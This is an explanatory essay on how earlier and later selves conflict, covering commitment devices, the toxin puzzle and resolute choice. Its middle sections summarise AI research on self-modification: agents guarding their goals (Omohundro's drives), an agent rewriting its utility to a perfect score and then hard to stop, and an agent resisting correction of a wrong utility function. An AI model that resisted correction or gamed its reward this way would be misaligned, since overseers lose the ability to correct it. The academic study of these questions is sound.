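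A possible reply is that the drinker can treat the value of the new life as another uncertainty. If her present life is worth 50, and the new one is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, the operation has an expected value of 100 and she should have it. But this assumes that she values both lives on the same scale, and the operation may change her scale. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) discusses the general problem of taking actions that one knows are very likely to change one's values, again using parenthood as an example.

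The philosopher Krister Bykvist offers a way to choose the scale in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that what makes a life good for someone is how she feels about it while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. On this view, the drinker should judge the transhuman life by the transhuman self's feelings about it and her ordinary life by her own. This takes the later self seriously and explains why the earlier self's horror at the prospect isn't decisive. But if nothing else counts, then a life after an operation that left her delighted with anything at all would count as very good for her, even though she would have good reason to refuse the operation.

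### Wiser, or only more able

After the operation, the woman might still care about her health, her sister and her work, and understand much better than before what they require. If she then pours herself a whisky, she has probably learned something about whisky that her earlier self didn't know, so the earlier self should want her to have the key to the cabinet. But if she wakes up equally brilliant and no longer cares about her health or her sister, the earlier self should want to keep the key from her.

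In practice, the difference between them may not be clear. The landowner in Parfit's story might say that he has simply learned how the world works. One way to test this is to ask whether the young Russian would have agreed with him, given the same facts and time to think about them. If the landowner has found that peasants on other divided estates went hungry, the young man would have wanted to know, but if the landowner has just come to enjoy being rich, he could mention no fact that would have changed the young man's mind.

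The drinker's sister can't rely on this test after the operation. Either of the two women who might wake up would do things that baffle her and tell her that she now knows better. The woman who had stopped caring would have every reason to imitate the one who still cared, and could do it well. Most precautions would also treat the two alike, since anything that kept the whisky from one would keep it from the other. The best time to find out which of them will wake up is therefore before the operation, while the drinker can still cancel it. Asking the surgeons how the operation changes what people want will help her more than trying to guess what she will do tomorrow night.

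## Changing one's own values without creating an opponent

If the surgeons know how the operation changes what people want, they may be able to let the drinker choose to wake up with no taste for whisky. She would then have nothing to hide from her later self, however clever that self was. *Self-modification* is an agent's deliberate change to its own values, beliefs or way of deciding. It would also have helped the young Russian in Parfit's story. If he had taken a pill that kept him a socialist for life, he would not have needed the legal document or his wife's promise, because his older self would never have tried to keep the estates.

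But someone who can choose her later values can also choose badly, and create an opponent she would not otherwise have had.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. *Preference stability*, an article on LessWrong, explains why he will refuse it if he knows what it does. He expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad. His later self might be delighted with the result, but Gandhi makes the decision based on his current values.

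This argument doesn't depend on pacifism. The article's other example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that always does what it expects will produce the most paperclips. It won't change itself to stop pursuing paperclips, because it would then make fewer of them. The argument requires an agent that chooses actions by their results and understands how changing itself would affect its later actions. A less advanced agent might want to improve itself without altering its goals but be unable to tell which improvements would alter them.

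In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their own goals unless their designers counteract this. He called such tendencies "drives." He gave the example of an agent that loves books and could be altered by an arsonist to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would destroy books instead of collecting them, so the original agent would go to great lengths to keep the arsonist out.

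Agents would resist harmless changes for the same reason. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess-playing robot that resists being given an interest in checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument holds. In the paper's model, an agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses the utility function, the scale for ranking outcomes, that it will use from the next step on. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a constant factor $\gamma$ per step.

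Their example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the full score of 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. If the program keeps its original utility function, it will average 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. If it replaces the function, it will no longer try to win, and will average only 0.1 a step by the original function, for a total of 1.

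Whether an agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three kinds. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep choosing as it does now even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self would choose.

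| Agent | Value it puts on keeping its goal | Value it puts on rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent therefore types the command, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy can score higher by the agent's own measure. They warn that it might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might or might not type the command, much as a robot unaware of its circuits might damage them by driving into a rock. It resembles the economists' naive planner, who also makes plans that a later self will not follow.

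The realistic agent leaves the bug alone. According to the theorem about this agent, if it starts with the best possible policy by its original utility function, every policy it later switches to will do equally well by that function. It may still alter itself, for example to calculate faster, if it loses nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original standard, since that is what it is trying to do. But the theorem also rules out a gradual decline in which each version replaces itself with a slightly worse one.

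It does so under several assumptions:

- The agent always picks the best available action and never makes a mistake in working out which it is.
- It knows how each modification would affect its later choices.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification, and the world responds only to what it does, not to what its values are.
- Its utility at each step has an upper limit, and it discounts the future by a constant factor.
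- Nobody else can change its utility function.

The theorem also covers only situations the agent encounters, so a modified version might behave badly in others. It does not rule out a different kind of cheating, in which the chess program tampers with the board's software to make it report unearned wins.

People meet hardly any of these conditions. The drinker does not even discount the future by a constant factor, which gives her a good reason to modify herself.

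### A later self who wants to do the task

In the earlier example, a later self with a beta of 0.5 skipped a task that cost 6 units of effort and brought a benefit of 10 afterwards. Suppose that the earlier self can set her later beta to 1. When the time comes, the task is worth

$$-6+10=4$$

so the later self does it gladly. The earlier self needs no penalty, so it no longer matters how cheaply her later self could dodge one. The later self can know the whole plan, since she has no wish to upset it.

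Changing her values also works better than a penalty if she falls ill. If illness raises the effort of the task to 12, a later self with a beta of 1 values the task at $10-12=-2$ and stays in bed. She needs no list of exceptions, because she weighs the effort against the benefit as the earlier self would have.

For this task, any beta above 0.6 would be enough. But a later self with a beta of 0.7 would still skip a task with an immediate cost of 6 and a later benefit of 8, since $-6+0.7\times8=-0.4$, though the earlier self would want it done. With a beta above 1, the later self would do some tasks whose cost exceeded their benefit. The two selves agree about every task of this kind only if beta is 1.

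The earlier self has no such reason to change her own beta tonight. By her present values, it is best to have a drink now and be patient from tomorrow onwards. If the operation takes an unpleasant afternoon, she may also keep putting it off.

Strotz had shown that a constant discount rate is the only one that avoids conflict if the agent applies the same discount function at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the function to change as the agent gets older. Write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent puts at time $k$ on a reward at date $t$. They prove that the agent will never want to change its plans, in any environment, if and only if for each $k$ there is some number $\alpha_k$ such that

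$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

As the agent gets older, the remaining weights may all grow or shrink by the same factor, but their ratios must stay the same. If the agent gave a particular Friday twice as much weight as the next day when it was young, it must still do so on the Thursday night before.

An agent that cares equally about every date up to its fiftieth birthday and about nothing afterwards passes this test, because the birthday is a fixed date. An agent that only ever cares about the present step and the next one fails, because its horizon moves forward with it. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, such an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second step the 3/4 is within its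 horizon, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting for ever and gets nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would plan to take the 3/4 at the third step, and would then do so.

The test allows an agent to become more patient. Suppose it gives each date $t$, counted from the beginning of its life, a weight of $1/t^2$. At date 1, the next date has a quarter of the weight of the present one, but at date 10 it has about 83%. The agent still never abandons a plan, because the weight of each date stays fixed. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which discusses the same test, describes a time-consistent function whose horizon lengthens with age as an effective way to discount. People often become more far-sighted as they get older, and this need not put them in conflict with their earlier selves.

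Small departures from the rule do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged by the first self's standard, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the discount weights used at successive times, so rounding errors can't ruin a plan.

An agent with a larger inconsistency can treat its later selves as "opponents" in a game and work backwards from what they will do. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first self weights rewards at dates 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 at date 1, which it values at 8, or take 1 at date 1 and leave a choice to the second self, who weights dates 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The first self would like the second to choose a reward of 1 at date 2 and 3 at date 3, for a total value of $2+1+6=9$. But the second self values that choice at 6 and would prefer a single reward of 3 at date 2, which it values at 9. That would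 leave the first self with a total value of only 5, so it takes the reward of 4 at date 1. If it could give the second self its own weights for dates 2 and 3, it would get 9 instead of 8.

### A million dollars a pill

The murder pill is easy to refuse because all of its effect comes at once. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a weaker pill, which makes Gandhi 1% less reluctant to murder and comes with \$1 million. Gandhi would still be a pacifist after taking it, and he could give the money to charity, so he takes the pill. Then somebody offers him another on the same terms.

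Suppose that he would be willing to take five pills but no more. One way to model this is to let him count each million as 1 unit of good and put the harm from $d$ pills at $d^2/10$. He then values taking $d$ pills at

$$d-\frac{d^2}{10}$$

which is highest at five pills, where it is 2.5. Ten pills are worth nothing to him, and a hundred are worth −900.

But once he has taken five pills, the Gandhi who decides about the sixth is only 95% as reluctant to kill as the original. He judges harm by his new values, so five more pills look just as attractive to him as the first five did. At 90% he takes five more, and so on until he is murdering people in the streets of Delhi. He never chose to become a murderer, and at each stage he meant to stop after five more pills.

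That plan is a mistake because each Gandhi expects his later self to carry out his present intention, although the pills will have changed that later self. He is reasoning like the ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. A realistic Gandhi would foresee the slide and refuse the first pill, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem. But he would also have to refuse \$5 million for a change he considers worthwhile, because he couldn't trust himself at 95%.

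Alexander's solution is a fence. Gandhi picks five pills as the limit and binds himself to it, either by swearing an oath or by giving a friend his most valuable possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth. The exact position of the fence hardly matters, since in the model stopping at six would be worth 2.4 instead of 2.5. But he must never move it, because the 95% Gandhi will want to put up a fence of his own at 90%. Alexander says the same about a man playing a computer game late at night, for whom the passing of time has the same effect as the pills. If he stops at midnight, a conspicuous time, he can keep to it, but if he allows himself until ten past, he will have the same argument for twenty past.

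If Gandhi relies on the friend, the fence is an ordinary commitment device with the usual weaknesses. The 95% Gandhi thinks he would gain 2.5 by taking five more pills, so the fence works only if he values the possessions at more than that and can't get them back or change the friend's mind. The friend's great advantage is that he hasn't taken any pills.

If Gandhi relies on the oath, the 95% Gandhi has to enforce it himself. He may do so, because the pills affect only his reluctance to murder and may leave his respect for oaths unchanged. Someone who is going to change one of her values can protect that value by relying on other values that will stay the same. For example, if the operation was going to weaken the drinker's concern for her health but not her loyalty to her sister, she could promise her sister that she would look after herself.

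### Mistakes that grow

The realistic agent in the theorem never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it makes small ones. They consider an agent whose choice at the outset may fall short of the best possible one by up to $\epsilon$, counting all the discounted utility to come. If this agent can modify itself, then by step $t$ its expected losses from that point on can be as large as

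$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is all the utility there is to lose.

With $\gamma=0.9$ again, the agent can never have more than 10 ahead of it. If $\epsilon=0.01$, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23, about 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67.

Discounting causes this. Suppose the agent considers a modification that will make it completely useless from step 67 onwards. The loss is 10 units of utility measured at step 67, but less than 0.01 when discounted to the first step, so an agent that can be wrong by 0.01 may overlook it. If the agent could not modify itself, it would still make small errors at step 67, but they would be no bigger than at the start.

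Tětek and colleagues' bounds show that the loss from other kinds of error does not increase with time. This applies to an agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most $2\times0.01/(1-0.9)=0.2$, however long it has been modifying itself. Every modification it makes has to preserve what it has, as judged by its own values, so it passes on the original error without enlarging it.

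This is a worst case, since Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. They do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their result matters less to an agent that really does care so little about the distant future, because it has lost at most 0.01 by its own discounted measure. Someone who discounts only because distant consequences are too hard to calculate should take the result more seriously. She may approve a change to her character because it is convenient this year, without working out how it will affect her in twenty years.

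### Trusting a successor's reasoning

An agent might try to avoid such mistakes by changing itself only when it can prove that the change is safe. *Tiling agents* uses the word "tile" for an agent that creates similar or better versions of itself, which in turn create others, like a pattern repeating across a floor. The original agent needs a reason to trust that all its successors will keep its goals. If every version reasons in the same logical system, it might seem enough to prove that whatever a later version concludes will be true.

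In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this is harder than it looks. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. If the successor is to be more capable, the agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. So it has to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

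Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if statement S has a proof in this system, then S is true" can also prove S itself. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can prove directly that the action is safe. A system that could prove that everything it proves is true could prove anything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent can avoid it by giving the successor a weaker logical system, whose proofs it can trust, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

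People trust their later reasoning without proof, judging from how well they have reasoned before that it is probably sound. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. They then look for conditions under which such an agent would not want to modify itself.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai. An updateless agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act before it knew which situation it would be in. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars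 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent \$10, so most agents would refuse unless somebody had bound them to pay. The updateless agent pays without being bound, because each later self does what the earlier one would have bound it to do.

The simplest version of the theory chooses a response to every possible situation in one calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as results depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the two are equally good. But they find the result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later self to trust. Real agents have to do some new thinking when they get to a decision.

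A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other self presses red, then pressing red is worth \$4 on average and pressing green only \$2. So it presses red, and its other self may do the same for the same reason. Such an agent would like to rewrite itself. To show that an agent won't rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues first have to assume that it never gets into such traps. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with narrower ones. They present all their theorems as sketches.

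The theorems also require an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove this requirement. It argues that if one of the main assumptions is off by a small amount, self-modification can look better than it is by at most that amount, and that the errors at different steps of the argument add up instead of multiplying. In an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error then shrinks towards zero. One version of the argument still requires that what the agent does in one situation reveals nothing about what it would do in another, and a different version requires the agent to explore.

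This proof needs independent checking. Even if it is right, an average that shrinks towards zero still allows an occasional large error. Such errors may be tolerable in an agent that can learn from a bad decision and make a better one next time. But an agent that mistakenly took a murder pill even once would no longer want to correct the mistake.

### When others respond to one's values

These theorems assume that other people care only about what an agent does. But people often also care about what it wants or what state it is in, and then changing its values can leave the agent better off, as judged by its current values.

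In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines an armed robber who breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he hands over the gold in his safe. The police are too far away to arrive in time. Handing over the gold might not save the family, since the robber may kill them all to stop them from reporting his car's number. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short while, then tells the robber that he loves his children and would like him to kill them. Threats and torture are useless against someone in that state, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

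Taking the drug is sensible, although it gives the man a later self with dreadful judgement. He creates that self on purpose because it can do something he can't, and he has some protection against it because the drug soon wears off. He might still hurt the children himself before then. He could avoid that risk if he were able to behave exactly as a drugged man would without taking the drug. Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption allows their agents to do this, but a frightened father probably couldn't.

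A system can also benefit from permanently changing its values. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a system that has become very poor might let a marketer pay it to adopt the goal of promoting his products. A defeated military system would rather accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation". In each case the system gives up part of what it wants because it expects to lose more by refusing.

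Two agents can also both gain by swapping values. erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, asked readers what could persuade Gandhi to take the pill. In one commenter's example, Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose, and Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. If they swap values, Alex will paint and Beth will compose with enthusiasm, so both will get more of what they originally valued. They could instead agree to work for each other, but then each would have to check that the other was really trying.

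In the murder-pill argument, an agent judges a change to its values by its present values. Those sometimes favour the change, so the argument does not show that an agent will always keep its values. It also suggests that the agent should be careful about how any reward is paid. If Gandhi takes the pills to raise money for charity, the money should go directly to the charity before he takes any, because he may later want to spend it differently.

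### Whether a later self is one's property

If people could easily give their later selves the values they have now, it might seem irrational not to. They would lose nothing they care about, and they would avoid all the conflicts that penalties and locked cabinets can only limit. One objection is that a slave owner could reason the same way. If he could easily make his slaves want whatever he wants, it would suit him to do so, but nobody would think that this justified it. If the objection is right, an earlier self also needs a better reason than its own advantage for doing this to a later one.

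This argument is weak as it stands. The slave owner would also want to keep his slaves from dying of neglect, but that doesn't mean people should neglect their later selves. The comparison works better with a friend. Someone who could easily make her friend share all her preferences might well decide not to, and nobody would call her irrational. Perhaps people may take the same attitude to their later selves.

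There is a difference, though. The friend already has preferences, and by those preferences the change would harm him. When the drinker asks the surgeons to remove her taste for whisky, nobody yet exists who wants tomorrow's whisky and will have to go without. In this respect self-modification seems fairer than opposition. The young Russian's document takes estates from a landowner who wants them, but a pill that kept him a socialist would leave no such landowner to complain. (Those who think that the wishes of merely possible people count will be less impressed.)

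But even if the later self approves of the change and has no complaints, that doesn't show the earlier self was entitled to make it, because the earlier self chose the values that the later self judges by. The later self would approve of almost any change that also made it like the results. The murderous Gandhi would be glad he took the pill, and the chess program would give itself a perfect score.

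The earlier self's approval is not enough either. erratio compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is terrible and will never improve. Someone offers him a pill that would cure him permanently, with no side effects. He refuses because he doesn't want his future self to be deluded into thinking everything is fine. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, yet most people would want Gandhi to refuse his pill and Charlie to take his. One reader suggested appealing to something else Charlie cares about, such as a family who suffer because of his depression. That might persuade him, but refusing would be a mistake even if he had no family. He refuses partly because he believes his life will never improve, and his illness may be causing that belief.

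Charlie shows what can go wrong when an agent makes its present values permanent. Everitt and colleagues describe the same danger in their realistic agent, which will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If the designers meant its utility function to improve as it learned, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because every later improvement is a loss by its present standard. An earlier self who fixed all her values at twenty would also preserve her mistakes. People seem to understand this, since they travel, study and start families knowing this will probably change what they care about.

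Still, choosing a later self's values is not obviously less respectful than leaving them to chance, when they may come from advertising or from the comfort of owning an estate. Parents also shape their children's values without regarding the children as property. The objection is strongest against changes that would stop the later self from ever reconsidering, and much weaker against a change that only removes an obstacle to acting on her own judgement. Raising the drinker's beta to 1 is the second kind of change, because she could still decide that the task isn't worth doing, as she would if she fell ill.

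The young Russian's pill is harder to judge. If it only kept the comforts of wealth from changing his values, he could still give up socialism on learning that it had made the peasants poorer, and he would have done little wrong by taking it. If it kept him a socialist whatever he learned, it would stop him from becoming the selfish landowner he feared, but also from changing his mind if he found out he was wrong.

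## Reaching agreement between earlier and later selves

An earlier self can avoid conflict with her later self without changing the later self's values if the later self has her own reasons to carry out the plan. In that case, the later self's memory of the plan helps, because she can't keep an agreement she has forgotten.

### One choice as a sign of the next

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes self-control as a bargain among a person's successive selves. An alcoholic who has stopped drinking would rather stay sober for good than go back to drinking, but one last binge today followed by sobriety from tomorrow looks better than either. But tomorrow's self will be much like today's and will find the same idea just as attractive. If she binges today, she has less reason to believe that she will stop tomorrow, so her real choice may be between never drinking and always drinking.

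The task example works in the same way. At the moment of choice, the task was worth −1 to the later self, so she skipped it. But a similar task next week is worth $0.5\times(-6)+0.5\times10=2$ to her today, because its effort and its benefit are both still in the future. If she believes that she will do next week's task only if she does today's, she compares doing both with doing neither:

$$-1+2=1$$

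She therefore does today's task willingly, with no penalty for her to dodge. Treating separate choices as a package like this is called *bundling*.

She doesn't have to be certain of the link. If doing today's task raises the chance that she will do next week's by $d$, it is worth $-1+2d$ to her, so doing it is worthwhile if $d$ is more than a half. If it raised the chance of each of ten later tasks by $d$, it would be worth $-1+20d$, and a rise of just over five percentage points would be enough.

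But today's choice might only be a sign of next week's, not a cause of it. If she is in a conscientious mood this month, she will probably do both tasks, so doing today's is good news about next week's but doesn't help bring it about. According to causal decision theory, which Gallow defended in the cases with oracles, she should ignore that news and skip the task. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose whichever act would be the best news, so she should do the task.

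For today's choice to *cause* next week's, next week's self needs a reason to do a task that is also worth −1 to her. If no further task follows, she has nothing to gain and will skip it whatever happened today. Today's self can work this out, so she skips too. The same reasoning applies backwards from any last task that everyone knows about in advance, so a causal bargain can't produce the 1 unit in the two-task example.

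A bargain of this kind needs an open end. Suppose that after each task there is a chance $c$ of another, and that the selves expect one another to do the tasks until somebody skips one, and never again after that. Doing the present task is then worth

$$-1+2(c+c^2+c^3+\dots)=-1+\frac{2c}{1-c}$$

which is positive when $c$ is above one-third. But if every self expects the others to skip regardless, each of them does best to skip, so that pattern sustains itself as well.

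The weak point is the idea that one lapse ends everything. After a lapse, the remaining selves would all gain from a fresh start, and a clever later self can see this beforehand. If next week's self is going to forgive today's lapse, the lapse costs nothing. Excuses do similar damage. Someone who skips a task because it is her birthday can tell herself that this proves nothing about ordinary days. (An alcoholic who starts again on 2 January has the opposite problem, since she has wasted the best occasion for stopping and can hardly expect to do better on some Tuesday in March.)

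Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* shows that people's tendency to distort their memories of their conduct, or their explanations for it, limits their self-regulation. A later self with a perfect memory can still argue about why she lapsed, but she can't pretend that she never did, so the bargain should hold better with her than with a forgetful self.

### The toxin puzzle

Unlike bundling, the imaginary offer in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives the later self nothing to gain. A billionaire will pay someone \$1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she *intends* to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she qualifies, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind.

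She would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. Her later self will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Because she knows this tonight, she can't intend to drink it. She also can't form the intention now and plan to drop it in the morning, because anyone with that plan doesn't intend to drink the toxin.

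The contract forbids ordinary commitment devices, which would otherwise solve the problem. She can't, for example, hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or sign an agreement to give all her money to her least favourite political party if she doesn't. The contract also forbids hypnosis and forgetting.

Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly voluntary. People can't form an intention just because they would be rewarded for it, any more than they can form a belief that way, because an intention depends on reasons for doing the thing intended. In his puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives a person a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

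The two selves agree about what matters, since both think a million dollars is worth a day's illness. The obstacle to intending to drink the toxin is that the earlier self knows her later self will know the money has already arrived. Someone who wrongly believed that she had to drink the toxin to keep the money could easily form the intention.

Philosophers still disagree about why it is so hard to intend to drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* rejects the popular explanation that reasons for intending must be reasons for acting. It accepts that ordinary agents can't form the intention, but claims that some extraordinary ones could. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but concluded that the model was useless to a rational player because the action it recommended was irrational.

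### Keeping to a plan because one made it

*Resolute choice* means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even when one would choose differently if deciding afresh. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended it as rational. A resolute person expects to drink the toxin if she decides to, so she can intend it at midnight, collect the money and then drink. Someone who always chooses afresh avoids getting sick but doesn't get the money.

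Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes Gauthier's test for when to keep a commitment. An agent should keep it if she expects her life to go better than if she had never made any commitment. Suppose she values the million at 100 and the illness at -1. Drinking the toxin leaves her with 99, and without the commitment she would have had 0, so by Gauthier's test she should drink. Someone choosing afresh that afternoon would instead compare 99 with the 100 she would have after pouring the toxin away.

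The test rules out some plans. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, MacIntosh describes Gauthier's position that it is never rational to act on an intention if doing so leaves one's life worse than if one had never formed it, and that it is therefore not rational to form such an intention. Schelling's man who made himself miss the baseball game if he slept through his exercises had such a plan. If he sleeps in and then misses the game, he is worse off than if he had never made the rule. A resolute person would watch the game, unless letting himself off would undermine the rule on future mornings. So Gauthier's theory supports keeping plans that have made one better off, but it gives the later self no general reason to carry out penalties against herself.

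Gauthier had not always set this limit. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two men on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, so that threatening him is pointless. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die, but later revised his view. By the test that Mintoff quotes, the threatened man should hand over the coconut, because dying would leave him worse off than if he had never become someone who ignores threats.

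The same test still implies that people should drink the toxin, which critics think is wrong. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's responses to the puzzle. Levy's *On the Rationalist* argues that Gauthier has not ruled out what he calls rational irrationality, where it may be rational to make oneself do something even though doing it is irrational. The father in Parfit's story was sensible to take a drug that made him irrational in front of the robber, but that didn't make his actions under its influence sensible.

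Whether Gauthier or his critics are right depends partly on the question. Gauthier has the better answer about what sort of person to be in a world with such billionaires. His critics are right about what to do once the money is in the bank and the glass is in one's hand, because drinking then gains nothing. An earlier self cares mostly about the first question. She wants her later self to be resolute, whether or not drinking is rational when the afternoon comes.

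Ordinary temptation is a harder case for Gauthier than the toxin. In the task example, the later self values doing the task at −1. If she had never planned to do it, she would have skipped it and been at 0. By her own standard at that moment, keeping the commitment leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so the test supports keeping it only if her life is judged by somebody else's standard. The landowner in Parfit's other story could say the same about his estates.

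### Asking the morning after

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain why two simple rules for the later self are unsatisfactory. If she follows her preferences at the time of action, she gives in to temptation. If she follows the preferences she had when she made the resolution, she hardly seems to be an agent when the time comes, and is more like a machine locked into a plan.

Michael Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, considered a third point in time, the end of the plan. According to his *no-regret condition*, as the notes describe it, a person should stick to a resolution only if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have kept it and would regret having broken it.

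This condition separates cases that resolute choice treats alike. The drinker will be glad in the morning if she abstained and sorry if she didn't, so she should keep her resolution. The woman with the toxin will have her million either way and won't regret pouring the toxin away, so she has no reason to drink it. The landowner won't regret keeping his estates unless his socialism comes back, so the condition gives him no reason to carry out his younger self's plan.

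In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Hinchman calls this later viewpoint "twice-future" because it looks back on the relation between the intending self and the acting self. He compares its role to that of potential co-conspirators in a commitment between people. But he thinks Bratman's condition has a counterexample and that the important question is whether the acting self had good reason to trust the self that made the plan.

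A drinker's judgment is also biased the morning after, when the pleasure is over but she still has the headache. Suppose a glass of birthday champagne brings 10 units of pleasure and 7 of misery. She would be right to drink it by her standards the night before, but in the morning she may feel only the misery. If she had foolishly resolved to drink nothing on her birthday, her regret might make the resolution seem wise anyway.

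Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, explains Richard Holton's view that temptation often shifts people's judgement inappropriately, and that a resolution blocks the shift by combining an intention to do something with an intention not to let temptation change one's mind about it. A resolute chooser in McClennen's sense can reopen the question and still follow the plan, whereas Holton's approach protects the earlier conclusion by keeping her from reopening it too readily. The drinker can remember all her earlier reasoning and still decline to go through it again at nine in the evening.

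She should still reconsider if she falls ill or learns that the facts behind her plan were wrong. So she has to judge whether a new thought is a reason or a temptation without considering it so closely that it tempts her. Holton's argument also gives little support to drinking the toxin, because the woman who sees in the afternoon that drinking will gain her nothing has made no mistake.

### Bargaining with someone who has gone

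Schelling doubted that people could make contracts with themselves, because whoever made the promise can always cancel it. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself would help in his toxin puzzle, but only for those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from one. Levy denies that an intention is a binding promise to oneself.

If the selves count as two parties, the earlier one faces the worse problem that she won't be there to reward or punish the later one for what she does. If she cooks her later self's favourite dinner in return for a sober evening tomorrow, her later self can eat the dinner and still have a whisky with it.

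But she can leave behind terms that take effect after she has gone. Suppose the young Russian signs away all his estates to the peasants, and his later self, the landowner, can challenge the document in court. The landowner would have a 40% chance of winning everything back, and the case would cost him a tenth of the estates' value. If he sues, he can expect to end up with $40-10=30\%$ of their value, and the peasants can expect 60%. The young man could instead give the peasants 65% and leave the landowner 35%, on condition that the landowner loses his share if he sues. Suing is still worth 30% to the landowner, so he keeps the 35%. The peasants also do better, because they get 65% instead of an expected 60%.

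This bargain works because the landowner knows the plan, and it doesn't require him to be loyal or grateful to the young man. It does need a court to enforce it, so it isn't purely an agreement with oneself. A more able landowner would demand better terms. If his chance of winning were 90%, suing would be worth 80% to him, and the young man would have to leave him more than that. The peasants would get a little under 20%, which is still more than the 10% a fight would have left them.

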